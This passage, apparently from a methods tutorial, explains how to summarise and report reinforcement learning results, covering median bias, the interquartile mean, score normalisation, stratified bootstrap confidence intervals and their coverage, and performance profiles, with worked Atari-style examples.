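A summary score may measure the right thing and still be hard to estimate from a few runs. To measure how hard, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each score would be with many runs. They took five algorithms for Atari 100k (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) and added DrQ(ε), a version of DrQ that takes random actions at the standard rate. They trained each of the six algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games, for 15,600 runs. They then trained DER another 100 times per game to get a more accurate reference value for testing confidence intervals, which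 brought the total to 18,200 runs. The full set took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 GPU-days.

They then simulated small experiments by drawing N runs at random from the 100, with replacement, and computing the median over games. They did this 100,000 times. The medians show what different laboratories might have reported for the same algorithm if each had done N runs per game.

The simulated medians varied a great deal when they were based on 5 to 20 runs, as in the original papers. Some published medians were far above or below the average of the simulated ones. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that medians on Atari 100k need closer to 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough.

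#### Why the median is biased

Repeating a small experiment many times would not entirely solve this problem, because the sample median is also biased, meaning that its average over those repetitions differs from the true value. For SPR, the expected median with five runs per game differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs. That difference is more than a third of SPR's average advantage over DrQ(ε), which was 0.08. Giving both algorithms the same number of runs doesn't reliably cancel the bias, because its size and direction depend on the algorithm.

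The mean does not have this problem. Luck on one game moves the mean up or down by a fixed fraction of the change in that game's average, and over many repetitions the good and bad luck cancel. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{X}_m\right] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[X_m]$$

for any number of runs. With the median, luck also affects which game ends up in the middle.

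A small example shows how this causes bias. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.4 on one game and 2.0 on another, while on a third it scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.4, 0.5 and 2.0, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.4 when the third game gives 0 and 1.0 when it gives 1, so the expected median is 0.7. With two runs per game it is 0.6, and with three it is 0.575. The bias is upward because a high average on the third game can raise the median to 1.0, but a low one can only lower it to 0.4, the first game's score.

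The bias can also be downward. If the two steady games scored 0 and 0.6 instead, the true median would still be 0.5, but the expected median with one run per game would be 0.3.

The IQM also depends on the order of the scores, so it is biased too, but much less than the median. For SPR, the expected IQM changed by 0.006 between 3 and 100 runs per game, while the expected median changed by 0.05. One reason is that the median uses task averages, and averages of three runs vary more than averages of 100. The IQM uses individual runs, whose spread doesn't depend on how many there are. Also, with 78 scores the IQM averages about 39 of them, so it barely changes if one score moves into or out of the middle half by chance.

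#### Precision with the same number of runs

An unbiased estimate can still vary too much to be useful. Statisticians call one estimator more efficient than another if it comes closer, on average, to the true value with the same amount of data. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

The mean, the IQM and the median of all runs each drop some share of the scores at each end and average the rest. The mean drops nothing, the IQM drops 25% at each end, and the median drops almost 50%. If the scores came from a single normal distribution, the IQM would need about 20% more scores than the mean for the same precision, and the median about 57% more. But if a few scores are extreme, they move the mean so much that dropping them improves the estimate. When Agarwal and colleagues compared different amounts of trimming on their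 Atari runs, with ten runs per game, the IQM did well for all the algorithms.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* tests how many runs it takes to detect an improvement by comparing SPR with a copy whose scores are all raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, it took 25 runs per game to detect a 25% gain and 100 runs per game to detect a 10% gain. For two algorithms on 26 games, 100 runs per game makes 5,200 runs, or about 650 to 1,080 GPU-days. Even that may be too few for a 10% gain, because when SPR was compared with itself, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%. The IQM needed far fewer runs than the median.

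### The dispute over trimming

The IQM is stable because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Patterson and colleagues argue that this hides an algorithm's shortcomings. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, some agents flew away from the landing site and kept losing points until the episode was cut off. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately. If fewer than a quarter of the runs on a task fail like this, an IQM for that task leaves out all of them. With PPO's 30% failure rate on pendulum-swingup, trimming a set of 100 runs would remove 25 of the 30 failures, and the other five would make up only a tenth of the remaining runs.

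In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) reject the IQM in favour of the mean, partly for simplicity and partly for a similar reason. A researcher who wants an algorithm that works reliably on every problem needs a score that includes the worst results.

The main reply is that the IQM was meant for whole suites, not single tasks. Patterson and colleagues accept this and report that the IQM's designers told them so. Some Atari games, such as Pong, are nearly trivial, while others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, are nearly impossible without prior knowledge. Extreme scores on these games reflect the games more than the algorithm, and leaving them out makes it easier to see how algorithms differ on the rest.

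This answers only part of the objection, because trimming depends only on a run's score, not on the reason for that score. If one of B's runs on game 3 fails and scores 0 instead of 0.80, B's IQM falls from 0.82 to 0.77, because the failed run drops out of the middle half and a lower score takes its place. The IQM would fall by the same amount if the run had scored −10. If the failure happens on game 1 instead, and a run scores 0 rather than 0.40, the IQM doesn't change, because that score was already in the lowest quarter. A failure therefore lowers the IQM over a suite when it happens on a game where the algorithm usually does well, but can leave it unchanged when it happens on one of the hardest games.

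In *SUN* (2026), a paper on agents that seek out novelty, one version of the method ranks second by the IQM but only fifth by the median on one of the paper's measures, because some of its runs collapse on the two hardest mazes. Those runs lower the task averages used to compute the median, but the IQM discards them. *SUN* presents this as a reason to use the IQM, because the IQM reports typical performance. Someone who needs an agent for hard mazes would probably prefer the median.

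*R2R2* (2026) takes the opposite view of its own results. Its method beats the baselines on the IQM, and by a larger margin on the mean. It argues that the baselines sometimes fail badly when they train many times on the same experience, and that the IQM hides those failures. That is plausible, but a few very high scores could also produce a larger lead in the mean. The average of the lowest quarter of runs, which Agarwal and colleagues suggest as an extra score, would help distinguish these explanations. In the invented example, that average is 0.20 for A and 0.37 for B.

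The mean is not a very good measure of reliability either, at least on Atari. It includes every failure, but very high scores can offset them. In the invented example, A has the higher mean despite doing worse on three of four games. Jordan and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their normalised scores generally lie between 0 and 1. Where scores can reach 50, the optimality gap suits their purpose better because it counts every shortfall in full and gives no credit for scores beyond the target.

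### How normalisation changes the result

All these summary scores depend on how the raw scores were rescaled. A common method is to divide an algorithm's score on each game by the score of a baseline, so that 1.2 means 20% better than the baseline. In the invented example, each algorithm can serve as the baseline for the other:

| Game | B divided by A | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
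| 2 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 1.07 | 1.10 |

On the same runs, B is 7% better on average when A is the baseline, but A is 10% better when B is the baseline. Both calculations are correct. Averages of ratios give extra weight to games where the baseline does poorly, so changing the baseline changes which games count most. Jordan and colleagues warn that choosing a single baseline can accidentally favour one algorithm.

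Papers on Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels, have often reported scores relative to PPO, because most of the methods they test extend it. If PPO reaches 5% of the possible range on a game and a new method reaches 20%, the new method scores 4.0 on that game, which can outweigh small losses on several others. Agarwal and colleagues compared PPO and five newer methods on Procgen with ten runs per game. When they scored the methods relative to PPO, a few games dominated the mean. The optimality gap was small for every newer method, since all did better than PPO and few scores fell short of the target.

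When they rescaled the same results by each game's estimated minimum and maximum, scores stayed below 1 and no game could dominate in this way. The optimality gap also showed how much room for improvement was left, though on this scale it is just one minus the mean. They recommend this rescaling for Procgen, partly because it also suits algorithms unrelated to PPO.

Another option is to rescale each game so that the worst algorithm in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only two algorithms, the winner of each game gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so an algorithm's mean is the share of games it won. A then scores 0.25 and B scores 0.75, which reverses their ranking by the ordinary mean. Bellemare and colleagues used this method alongside others in 2012, and pointed out that it doesn't measure how good the best algorithm is. On the game Venture, one of their agents scored 1.0, though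 none of them came close to a human's score.

The method of comparing an algorithm with a baseline also matters. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) argues that existing normalisations can be exploited through the weights given to different environments or fail to capture the property of interest, and proposes performance percentiles instead. A run's percentile is the share of the baseline's runs that score no higher than it does. Percentiles measure how often an algorithm beats the baseline rather than by how much, so one that nearly always wins by a little will get a high percentile even though the ratio of its score to the baseline's is modest.

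Jordan and colleagues applied both normalisations to eight algorithms on 14 small environments. Q-Parl2, a version of the classic Q-learning algorithm, came second by percentiles and last by ratios, while AC-Scaled came fifth by percentiles and first by ratios. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because they had about 334,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment. The ranking depended on the normalisation even though they had chosen the weights of the environments and baselines by a method designed to stop any algorithm from coming first merely because the weights suited it.

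A reference score must also be set under conditions similar to the agent's. Agarwal and colleagues decided against using human world records for their main Atari results because people set those records over many hours of play, while agents are tested on 30 minutes. In offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, the reference may come from the recordings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) defines a score of 1.0 as the average performance in the dataset. On this scale, an agent gets a higher score for the same performance if it learned from a weaker player.

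The choice of tasks also affects how much each kind of task counts towards a summary score. If a suite contains several slight variations of one environment, an ordinary average counts that environment several times. Omi and colleagues trained ten algorithms on up to 114 datasets and found that no algorithm was best on all of them. Smaller selections from these datasets, similar in size to established benchmarks, could give sharply different rankings. A summary score describes performance on a particular suite, even after trimming or rescaling.

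### Which score answers which question

The right score depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How well does the algorithm do in the middle range of the suite, judging from a few runs? | IQM |
| What is its average, if a very high score on one task can make up for low scores on others? | Mean |
| How far does it fall short of a target, counting every failure? | Optimality gap |
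| How bad are its worst results? | Mean of the lowest quarter of scores |
| How well does it do on the middle task? | Median of task means, with 50 to 100 runs per task on Atari 100k |
| How often does it fail on one particular task? | Share of failed runs, from many runs on that task |

For a typical Atari comparison with three to ten runs per game, the IQM and the optimality gap work well together. The IQM is fairly precise, and the optimality gap includes the low scores that the IQM leaves out. On suites where no score exceeds 1, the mean can replace the gap.

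Researchers should choose the summary score and the normalisation before they see the results. With four summary scores and several normalisations available, an author who chooses afterwards has a good chance of finding a combination that favours the new method, much like someone who reports only the best of ten runs.

The table of individual games is still worth printing, preferably with every run. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, the new method's IQM is 34% higher than a scaled-up competitor's, but the method is ahead on only 19 of the 26 games. Someone whose problem resembles one of the other seven could not tell from the IQM that the new method was not ahead there.

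B is the better choice for someone who wants reasonable results on all four games, and A may be better for someone who mainly cares about high scores on games like game 4. Both conclusions are based on three runs per game, and a single run of 7.00 accounts for over 40% of A's mean.

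## Putting an interval around the score

A's IQM of 0.70 and B's IQM of 0.82 would both change if someone trained the algorithms again, and a confidence interval estimates by how much. Unlike the mean, the IQM and the median have no simple formula for their intervals, because the scores determine which runs count. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the stratified bootstrap, which works the same way for any summary score.

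### The stratified bootstrap

The bootstrap uses the runs at hand as a stand-in for all the runs the algorithm could produce, and repeats the experiment on a computer by drawing from them:

1. For each task separately, draw N runs at random from that task's N runs, with replacement. Some runs will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the summary score from the M × N drawn scores.
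3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Sort the resulting summary scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

For A, one such resample might contain 0.10, 0.60 and 0.60 from game 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70 from game 2, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.00 from game 3, and 2.00, 2.00 and 3.00 from game 4. Its IQM is 4.70 / 6 = 0.78, compared with 0.70 for the actual runs.

"Stratified" means the program draws scores separately within each task. Every resample therefore has three runs of each game, as a repeat of the real experiment would. If the program instead drew twelve scores from the whole grid, some resamples would contain no runs of game 4 and others would contain six, and the interval would include variation that a repeat would not have.

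With four games and three runs there are only 27⁴ = 531,441 possible resamples, so the interval for the mean can be worked out exactly. A's mean is 1.40, with an interval of 0.91 to 2.13. B's is 1.00, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.14. A's interval is over four times as wide, almost entirely because of game 4. (The two intervals overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the algorithms differ, which takes an interval for the difference.)

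Larger experiments have too many possible resamples to list, so the program draws some at random. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) considers 1,000 adequate for a rough interval and advises 10,000 or more when accuracy matters. With 1,000, the value printed as the 2.5th percentile could easily be the 1.5th or the 3.5th. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 for summary scores and 2,000 for the shaded bands around curves, which require repeating the calculation at every point. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same two numbers, with 50 training seeds. Extra resamples make the calculation more precise but add no information about the algorithm, since they all come from the same few runs.

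### Percentile, basic and bias-corrected intervals

Step 4 gives the percentile interval, but there are other ways to turn the resamples into an interval. Let $\hat\theta$ be the summary score of the actual runs and $\theta^*_{p}$ the $p$-th percentile of the resampled scores. The first two are

$$\text{Percentile: } [\theta^*_{2.5},\ \theta^*_{97.5}] \qquad\qquad \text{Basic: } [2\hat\theta - \theta^*_{97.5},\ 2\hat\theta - \theta^*_{2.5}]$$

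The basic interval assumes that the observed score differs from the true value in the same way that resampled scores differ from the observed score. If some resampled scores are far above the observed score, the observed score may be far above the true value, so the interval extends further down. This reflects the percentile interval around the observed score. For A's mean, the basic interval is about 0.67 to 1.89, compared with 0.91 to 2.13 for the percentile interval.

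Flipping the interval around the estimate usually makes it worse when a few runs score very high. A small experiment often misses those runs and then underestimates both the mean and the spread, so the interval should extend further above the estimate than below it. The basic interval extends further below.

The bias-corrected interval (BC) reads off different percentiles if the resampled scores are not centred on the actual one. It starts from $z_0 = \Phi^{-1}(\text{share of resamples below } \hat\theta)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and uses the percentiles $\Phi(2z_0 - 1.96)$ and $\Phi(2z_0 + 1.96)$. If 55% of the resamples are below the actual score, $z_0$ is 0.126, and the interval runs from the 4.4th to the 98.6th percentile. The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa) adds a correction $a$ for skewness, which it estimates from how much the score changes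 when one run is left out:

$$\text{percentile used} = \Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 \pm 1.96}{1 - a\,(z_0 \pm 1.96)}\right)$$

In theory BCa is the best of the four because its errors shrink faster as the number of runs grows, but this advantage doesn't appear with few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found BCa less effective than the percentile interval on Atari 100k. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, tested samples of 2 to 20 and found that in many cases BCa intervals contained the true mean far less often than they should. For a suite of tasks with few runs, the percentile interval is the sensible default.

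### Three runs of one game

With three different scores on a single game, the probability that a resample contains only the lowest score is (1/3)³ = 1/27, or 3.7%. That is more than 2.5%, so the 2.5th percentile of the resampled averages is the lowest score. By the same argument, the 97.5th percentile is the highest score. The 95% percentile interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest, whatever the middle score is. For A on game 4, it is 2 to 7.

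If scores are distributed symmetrically, each run is equally likely to fall above or below the true mean. The range misses the mean only when all three runs fall on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

The usual alternative for a mean is the t-interval, which Patterson and colleagues recommend when scores are roughly normal:

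$$\bar{x} \pm t_N \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n - \bar{x})^2$$

The multiplier $t_N$ compensates for $s$ being only an estimate. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. Game 4 has an average of 4.00 and a standard deviation of √7 = 2.65, so the t-interval is 4.00 ± 4.30 × 2.65 / √3, or about −2.6 to 10.6.

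The lower end of the t-interval, −2.6, isn't believable, because an average that low on the human-normalised scale would be far worse than random play. The interval is exact only if the scores are normally distributed, which three runs are too few to check. But its width still reflects the uncertainty left by three runs better than the range of 2 to 7 does.

Some recent papers still bootstrap three runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares methods of training language-model agents, resamples three seeds and reports intervals for the improvement that exclude zero in three environments. It acknowledges that their coverage is only approximate with so few seeds. In any one environment, such an interval shows little more than that the improvement was positive for all three seeds. If the methods were equally good, all three differences would have the same sign a quarter of the time. The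 paper puts more weight on a better argument, that the new method did better in all nine comparisons (three seeds in each of three environments).

### Why more games help only partly

A suite of 26 games with three runs each has 78 scores, so the bootstrap can resample from far more data than the three scores of a single game. This solves one of the bootstrap's problems but not another.

On a single game, the average of N resampled runs has a variance of

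$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_n-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{s^2}{N}$$

The usual unbiased estimate is $s^2/N$, so the bootstrap variance is too small by a factor of (N − 1)/N, because the resampled runs vary around the average of the actual runs, which is closer to those runs than the true mean is. The variance of the mean over a suite is proportional to the sum of these per-task variances, so it is too small by the same factor, however many tasks there are. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) derives the same factor for strata in general.

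More tasks do help with the other problem, the error in each game's $s$. By chance, some games show too little spread and others too much, but these errors average out over many games. The suite's average also becomes closer to normal. The interval then extends $1.96\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ true standard errors on either side, which is 1.60 for three runs. A normal variable falls within 1.60 standard deviations of its mean 89% of the time.

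| Runs per game | Coverage for one game | Coverage for the mean of many games |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 89% |
| 5 | about 85% | 92% |
| 10 | about 90% | 94% |
| 30 | about 94% | 95% |

The middle column applies to normally distributed scores, and skewed scores usually make coverage worse. The last column applies when many games contribute to the noise. In the invented example, game 4 accounts for 98% of the variance of A's mean, so A's interval of 0.91 to 2.13 is almost a single-game interval, and its coverage is closer to 75% than 89%.

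One simple correction is to use a higher confidence level, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest for three runs. By the calculation above, a nominal 98.4% interval gives about 95% coverage with three runs per game, and a nominal 97.2% interval does so with five. Another correction comes from survey statistics. *Small area estimation using incomplete auxiliary information* (2026) uses a bootstrap that draws one unit fewer from each stratum than it contains and adjusts the weights to match. With three runs per game, that means drawing two. The resampled average then has exactly the right variance, $s^2/N$. Neither correction makes an interval for a single game with three runs reliable, because no resampled average can fall outside the range of the runs.

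For a mean over tasks, a t-interval also avoids the problem. Its standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{N}}$$

With three runs on each of 26 equally noisy games, the multiplier is only 2.01, because it is based on 26 estimates of the spread. If one game supplies nearly all the noise, the multiplier rises back to about 4. This gives an interval of roughly −0.2 to 3.0 for A and about 0.76 to 1.24 for B, both much wider than the bootstrap intervals.

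### Measured coverage

These calculations rest on assumptions about the scores that may not hold for real runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked intervals against their 200 runs per game of DER on Atari 100k. They drew small sets of runs 10,000 times, computed a 95% interval from each set, and counted how often the interval contained the value from all 200 runs.

Intervals for the average on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to get close to 95% coverage, and on many games coverage was still below 95% with 30 runs. Intervals for the mean, median or IQM over all 26 games needed only 5 to 10 runs. These numbers fit the table above fairly well.

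With 50 or more runs, coverage rose above 95%, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to error in the reference value. Part of the reason is that a set of 50 runs makes up a quarter of the 200 used to compute the reference. Its score is therefore usually closer to the reference than to the true value, so the interval contains the reference more often than it contains the true value.

Jordan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They treated roughly 334,000 runs for each pairing of eight algorithms and 14 small environments as the truth. From these they simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per pairing, and computed percentile bootstrap intervals with 10,000 resamples. When every environment and baseline had equal weight, the intervals failed too often in small experiments. They put the minimum at 100 runs in the main text but say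 in a figure caption that 50 are enough. They tested no sizes in between, so "roughly 50 to 100" is a reasonable reading.

When the weights were chosen so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights suited it, the intervals were valid with about ten or more runs, but only because they were so wide. Even with 100 runs, the average interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 under equal weights, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1.

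The biggest reason the two studies differ so much is probably that they set different tests. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether one interval contained one true value. Jordan and colleagues wanted to rank the algorithms, so they counted an experiment as a success only if all eight intervals were right. If eight independent intervals each have 94% coverage, which would count as good in the first study, all eight are right only 61% of the time.

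To allow for this, Jordan and colleagues divided the permitted 5% error by the number of algorithms times the number of environments, 8 × 14 = 112. Each interval then has a nominal level of about 99.96%, and only about two of the 10,000 resamples fall beyond each end. The bootstrap is least reliable that far out, because a few runs give little information about extreme results. A milder correction, dividing the error only by the number of algorithms, failed even more often in small experiments.

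Normalisation is also part of the explanation. Atari scores are scaled by a fixed human score, whereas Jordan and colleagues divided each algorithm's score by another algorithm's average, which they also had to estimate from the runs. That added a second source of noise. They also used the mean, which includes rare failures that an IQM may leave out. Using the mean can't be the whole explanation, because Agarwal and colleagues also tested intervals for the mean and found 5 to 10 runs sufficient.

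The two results are compatible. With ten runs per game, a percentile interval for one algorithm's IQM on Atari 100k contains the true IQM about as often as its confidence level implies, though the evidence comes from one algorithm. Fully ranking eight algorithms from such intervals takes many more runs.

### Rare failures

All these intervals estimate the spread from the available runs, so they fail when those runs don't include an important outcome. In Puddle World, for example, a set of ten DQN runs contains none of the rare failures 60% of the time. Patterson and colleagues took ten runs without a failure and compared several kinds of interval with the mean of 250 runs. The ten runs had similar scores, so most of the intervals were narrow, and four lay entirely above that mean. The t-interval doesn't solve this, because the standard deviation of ten good runs is also too small.

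If failures are bad enough to pull the true mean below the scores of all the good runs, a percentile interval computed from ten good runs lies entirely above the true mean. Since 60% of ten-run experiments contain no failure, the interval's coverage can't exceed 40%.

One interval, based on Bernstein's inequality, did contain the true mean. It uses known limits on the scores to allow for results that haven't occurred yet, but it covered most of the possible means. Patterson and colleagues needed up to 1,000 runs to detect a difference between DQN and another algorithm with this interval, compared with 30 with the percentile bootstrap.

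Owen describes a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage that explains this trade-off. If scores can come from any distribution with a finite mean, a method that guarantees 95% coverage of the mean must also include any other number, however far off, at least 95% of the time. A one-in-a-million run could score low enough to change the mean completely, and no feasible number of runs would rule that out. A useful interval therefore needs either an assumption about the distribution or a limit on the scores.

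### Newer intervals for small samples

Owen works on the first option, improving the approximation without assuming normal scores. His starting point is the bootstrap t, which resamples the t statistic instead of the mean. For each resample, it computes

$$t^* = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\bar{x}^* - \bar{x}}{\hat\sigma^*}$$

where $\bar{x}^*$ and $\hat\sigma^*$ are the mean and standard deviation of the resample. The percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the multipliers from the normal or t-distribution. This allows for skewness, and in small samples its coverage comes much closer to 95% than BCa's does, at the price of long intervals of very variable length.

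With three runs, the bootstrap t fails. A resample that repeats one run three times has a standard deviation of zero, so $t^*$ is infinite. As above, 3.7% of resamples contain only the lowest run and another 3.7% contain only the highest, so both ends of the interval are infinite.

Owen's remedy gives every run a random positive weight, so none drops out. The weights come from a Beta(1/2, 3/2) distribution, which often produces values close to zero but never zero itself, so the intervals are always finite. In his tests they were shorter than those of the ordinary bootstrap t, and their coverage was closer to 95% than BCa's. The method is promising for five to 20 runs on one task, but he designed it for a single sample, so it would need adapting for an IQM over a suite.

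If scores have known limits, as in Control Suite, Procgen or any task with a success rate, an interval can have guaranteed coverage. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides software that computes one such interval, the Gaffke interval, for scores that can take a known set of values. Mathematicians recently proved the interval's coverage, which had been a conjecture. In large samples it is as narrow as the normal interval. It doesn't apply to games without a maximum score.

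When each run either succeeds or fails, the Gaffke interval is the same as the older Clopper–Pearson interval. If all three runs succeed, it puts the success rate between 29% and 100%. The bootstrap gives 100% to 100%, since every resample also consists of three successes. The textbook formula based on the normal distribution also gives 100% to 100%. In simulations with success rates like those of computer-use agents, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) found that this formula had only 25% coverage with three attempts, while the Wilson interval, another formula for success rates, had about 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the bootstrap by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling, which gave acceptable coverage at every sample size it tested.

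### Resampling the games as well

A stratified bootstrap keeps the suite fixed, so its interval shows how the score might change with new runs on the same games. If each game has only one run, the interval has zero width because every resample contains the same runs.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling the tasks too when there are only one or two runs per task. In each resample, some tasks appear several times and others not at all. They did this for full-length Atari results that included MuZero, with one run per game, and Muesli, with two. The intervals were much wider than those from resampling runs alone, because algorithms score very differently on easy and hard games.

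The same happens in the invented example. Resampling A's four game averages (0.30, 0.50, 0.80 and 4.00) gives an interval of 0.40 to 3.13 for the mean, compared with 0.91 to 2.13 when the games are fixed. The upper end comes from resamples in which game 4 appears three times. (The spread between game averages already includes noise from the runs, so resampling the runs as well counts some of that noise twice.)

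The wider interval is about how the algorithm would score on another set of games of the same kind. But people chose the games in the suite instead of sampling them at random, and several may be similar to each other, so the interval isn't the right one for a claim about Atari games in general. It is better read as a measure of how much the result depends on which games are in the suite. For a claim about the 26 games of Atari 100k, the narrower interval is appropriate, and computing it requires more than one run per game.

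### Reading a printed "±"

Many papers print results as a mean followed by "±" and a number, and the number can mean several things. Suppose five runs on one task have a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√5 = 0.09, and the t-interval extends 2.78 × 0.09 = 0.25 on either side. All of the following are correct descriptions of the same five runs:

| What follows the "±" | Value | What it describes |
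|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.20 | How much single runs differ |
| Standard error | 0.09 | Typical error of the mean |
| 95% interval, percentile bootstrap | about 0.16 | Uncertainty of the mean, with about 85% coverage |
| 95% interval, normal formula | 0.18 | Uncertainty of the mean, with 88% coverage |
| 95% interval, t formula | 0.25 | Uncertainty of the mean, with 95% coverage if scores are normal |

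The normal formula uses 1.96 instead of 2.78. Its coverage falls to 81% with three runs, but it remains common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as the simple choice before recommending the bootstrap as often more robust. A "±" can also report a bootstrap interval. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) computes percentile intervals and prints half their width, because they were nearly symmetric. An appendix explains this, but a reader who sees only the table might take the number for a standard deviation.

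When comparing two results, it matters whether the ± values are 95% intervals or standard errors. Suppose one algorithm scores 0.60 ± 0.09 and another 0.75 ± 0.09. If the ± values are 95% intervals, the gap is fairly convincing. If they are standard errors from five runs, each 95% t-interval extends 0.25 on either side of the mean, and the gap could easily be chance. Patterson and colleagues advise against printing standard errors at all, because they work like confidence intervals with a low confidence level. With five normally distributed scores, the mean plus or minus one standard error contains the true mean only 63% of the time.

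None of the intervals in the table shows where the next run is likely to land. The standard deviation gives a rough idea, but Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, a range that contains, say, 90% of all future runs, with 95% confidence. It is found by taking percentiles of the observed runs and widening the range between them to allow for the small sample, without assuming any particular distribution. This method needs many runs, because the range from the lowest to the highest of five runs has only an 8% chance of containing 90% of future runs, and raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs.

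Sometimes it is unclear whether an interval is labelled correctly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2026) report results from 20 training seeds on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with intervals labelled as 95% bootstrap intervals. For DQN on Asterix, the mean is 284.38 and the interval is 112.88 to 455.88, exactly 171.50 on either side. Most of the other intervals are just as symmetric. Percentile bootstrap intervals almost never are, so these were probably calculated as the mean plus or minus a margin. Three of the intervals have zero width, which would require 20 identical scores.

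If the Asterix interval is a t-interval over 20 runs, the multiplier is 2.09 and the standard deviation of the runs is 171.50 × √20 / 2.09, or about 367. That is larger than the mean, and scores in this game can't be negative, so a few runs probably scored far above the rest.

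## Drawing the whole distribution: performance profiles

A summary score reduces an algorithm's results to one number, and an interval shows only how far off that number might be. A performance profile is a curve that shows all the scores. Its height at each score is the share of runs that scored higher, so a reader can see whether a good average comes from steady results or a few very high ones.

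### From solver times to game scores

Performance profiles come from research on optimisation software. A solver, in that field, is a program that looks for the best solution to a mathematical problem, and researchers usually compare solvers by computing time. Average times depend mostly on the few hardest problems, and a solver that fails on a problem has no time to average. Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, therefore divided each solver's time on a problem by the fastest solver's time on the same problem. If $t_{p,s}$ is the time of solver $s$ on problem $p$, and there are $n_p$ problems, then

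$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}, \qquad \rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n_p}\,\#\{p : r_{p,s} \leq \tau\}$$

The profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of problems that the solver finishes within $\tau$ times the best time. At τ = 1 it gives the share of problems on which the solver is fastest. The curve then rises and levels off at the share of problems the solver can solve at all. On 44 control and estimation problems, a solver called LOQO was fastest on about 61%, but another, SNOPT, solved over 90% if the user could wait. (*Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits Grishagin, and Strongin and Sergeyev, with earlier graphs of this kind, which Dolan and Moré apparently didn't know about.)

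Agarwal and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. They count runs instead of problems and use the normalised score instead of a ratio to the best competitor. Their curve falls from left to right because fewer runs exceed a higher score. In both versions, a higher curve is better.

### Drawing the curve

For M tasks and N runs per task, the height of the profile at score τ is

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

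where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To draw it with a confidence band:

1. Choose a list of score levels τ that covers the range of the scores.
2. At each level, compute the share of runs above it.
3. Resample the runs within each task, as for any stratified bootstrap, and compute the whole curve again. Repeat this many times.
4. At each level, sort the resampled heights and shade the region between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

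The invented example is small enough to work out the bands exactly:

| Score level τ | A: runs above τ | A: 95% band | B: runs above τ | B: 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 50–83% | 75% | 58–92% |
| 1.0 | 25% | 25–25% | 33% | 25–50% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 0–25% | 8% | 0–25% |

B's curve is at least as high as A's at every level below 1.5, and A's is at least as high as B's from 1.5 upwards. The curves cross, so neither algorithm is better at every level. Someone who needs a score of 0.5 would prefer B, and someone who needs more than 2.0 would prefer A. But the bands overlap so much that twelve runs of each algorithm are too few to establish either preference.

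Some papers count runs at or above τ instead of strictly above it. The two counts differ when a score equals τ. For example, A has three runs above 1.0 but four at or above it.

### Reading summary scores off the curve

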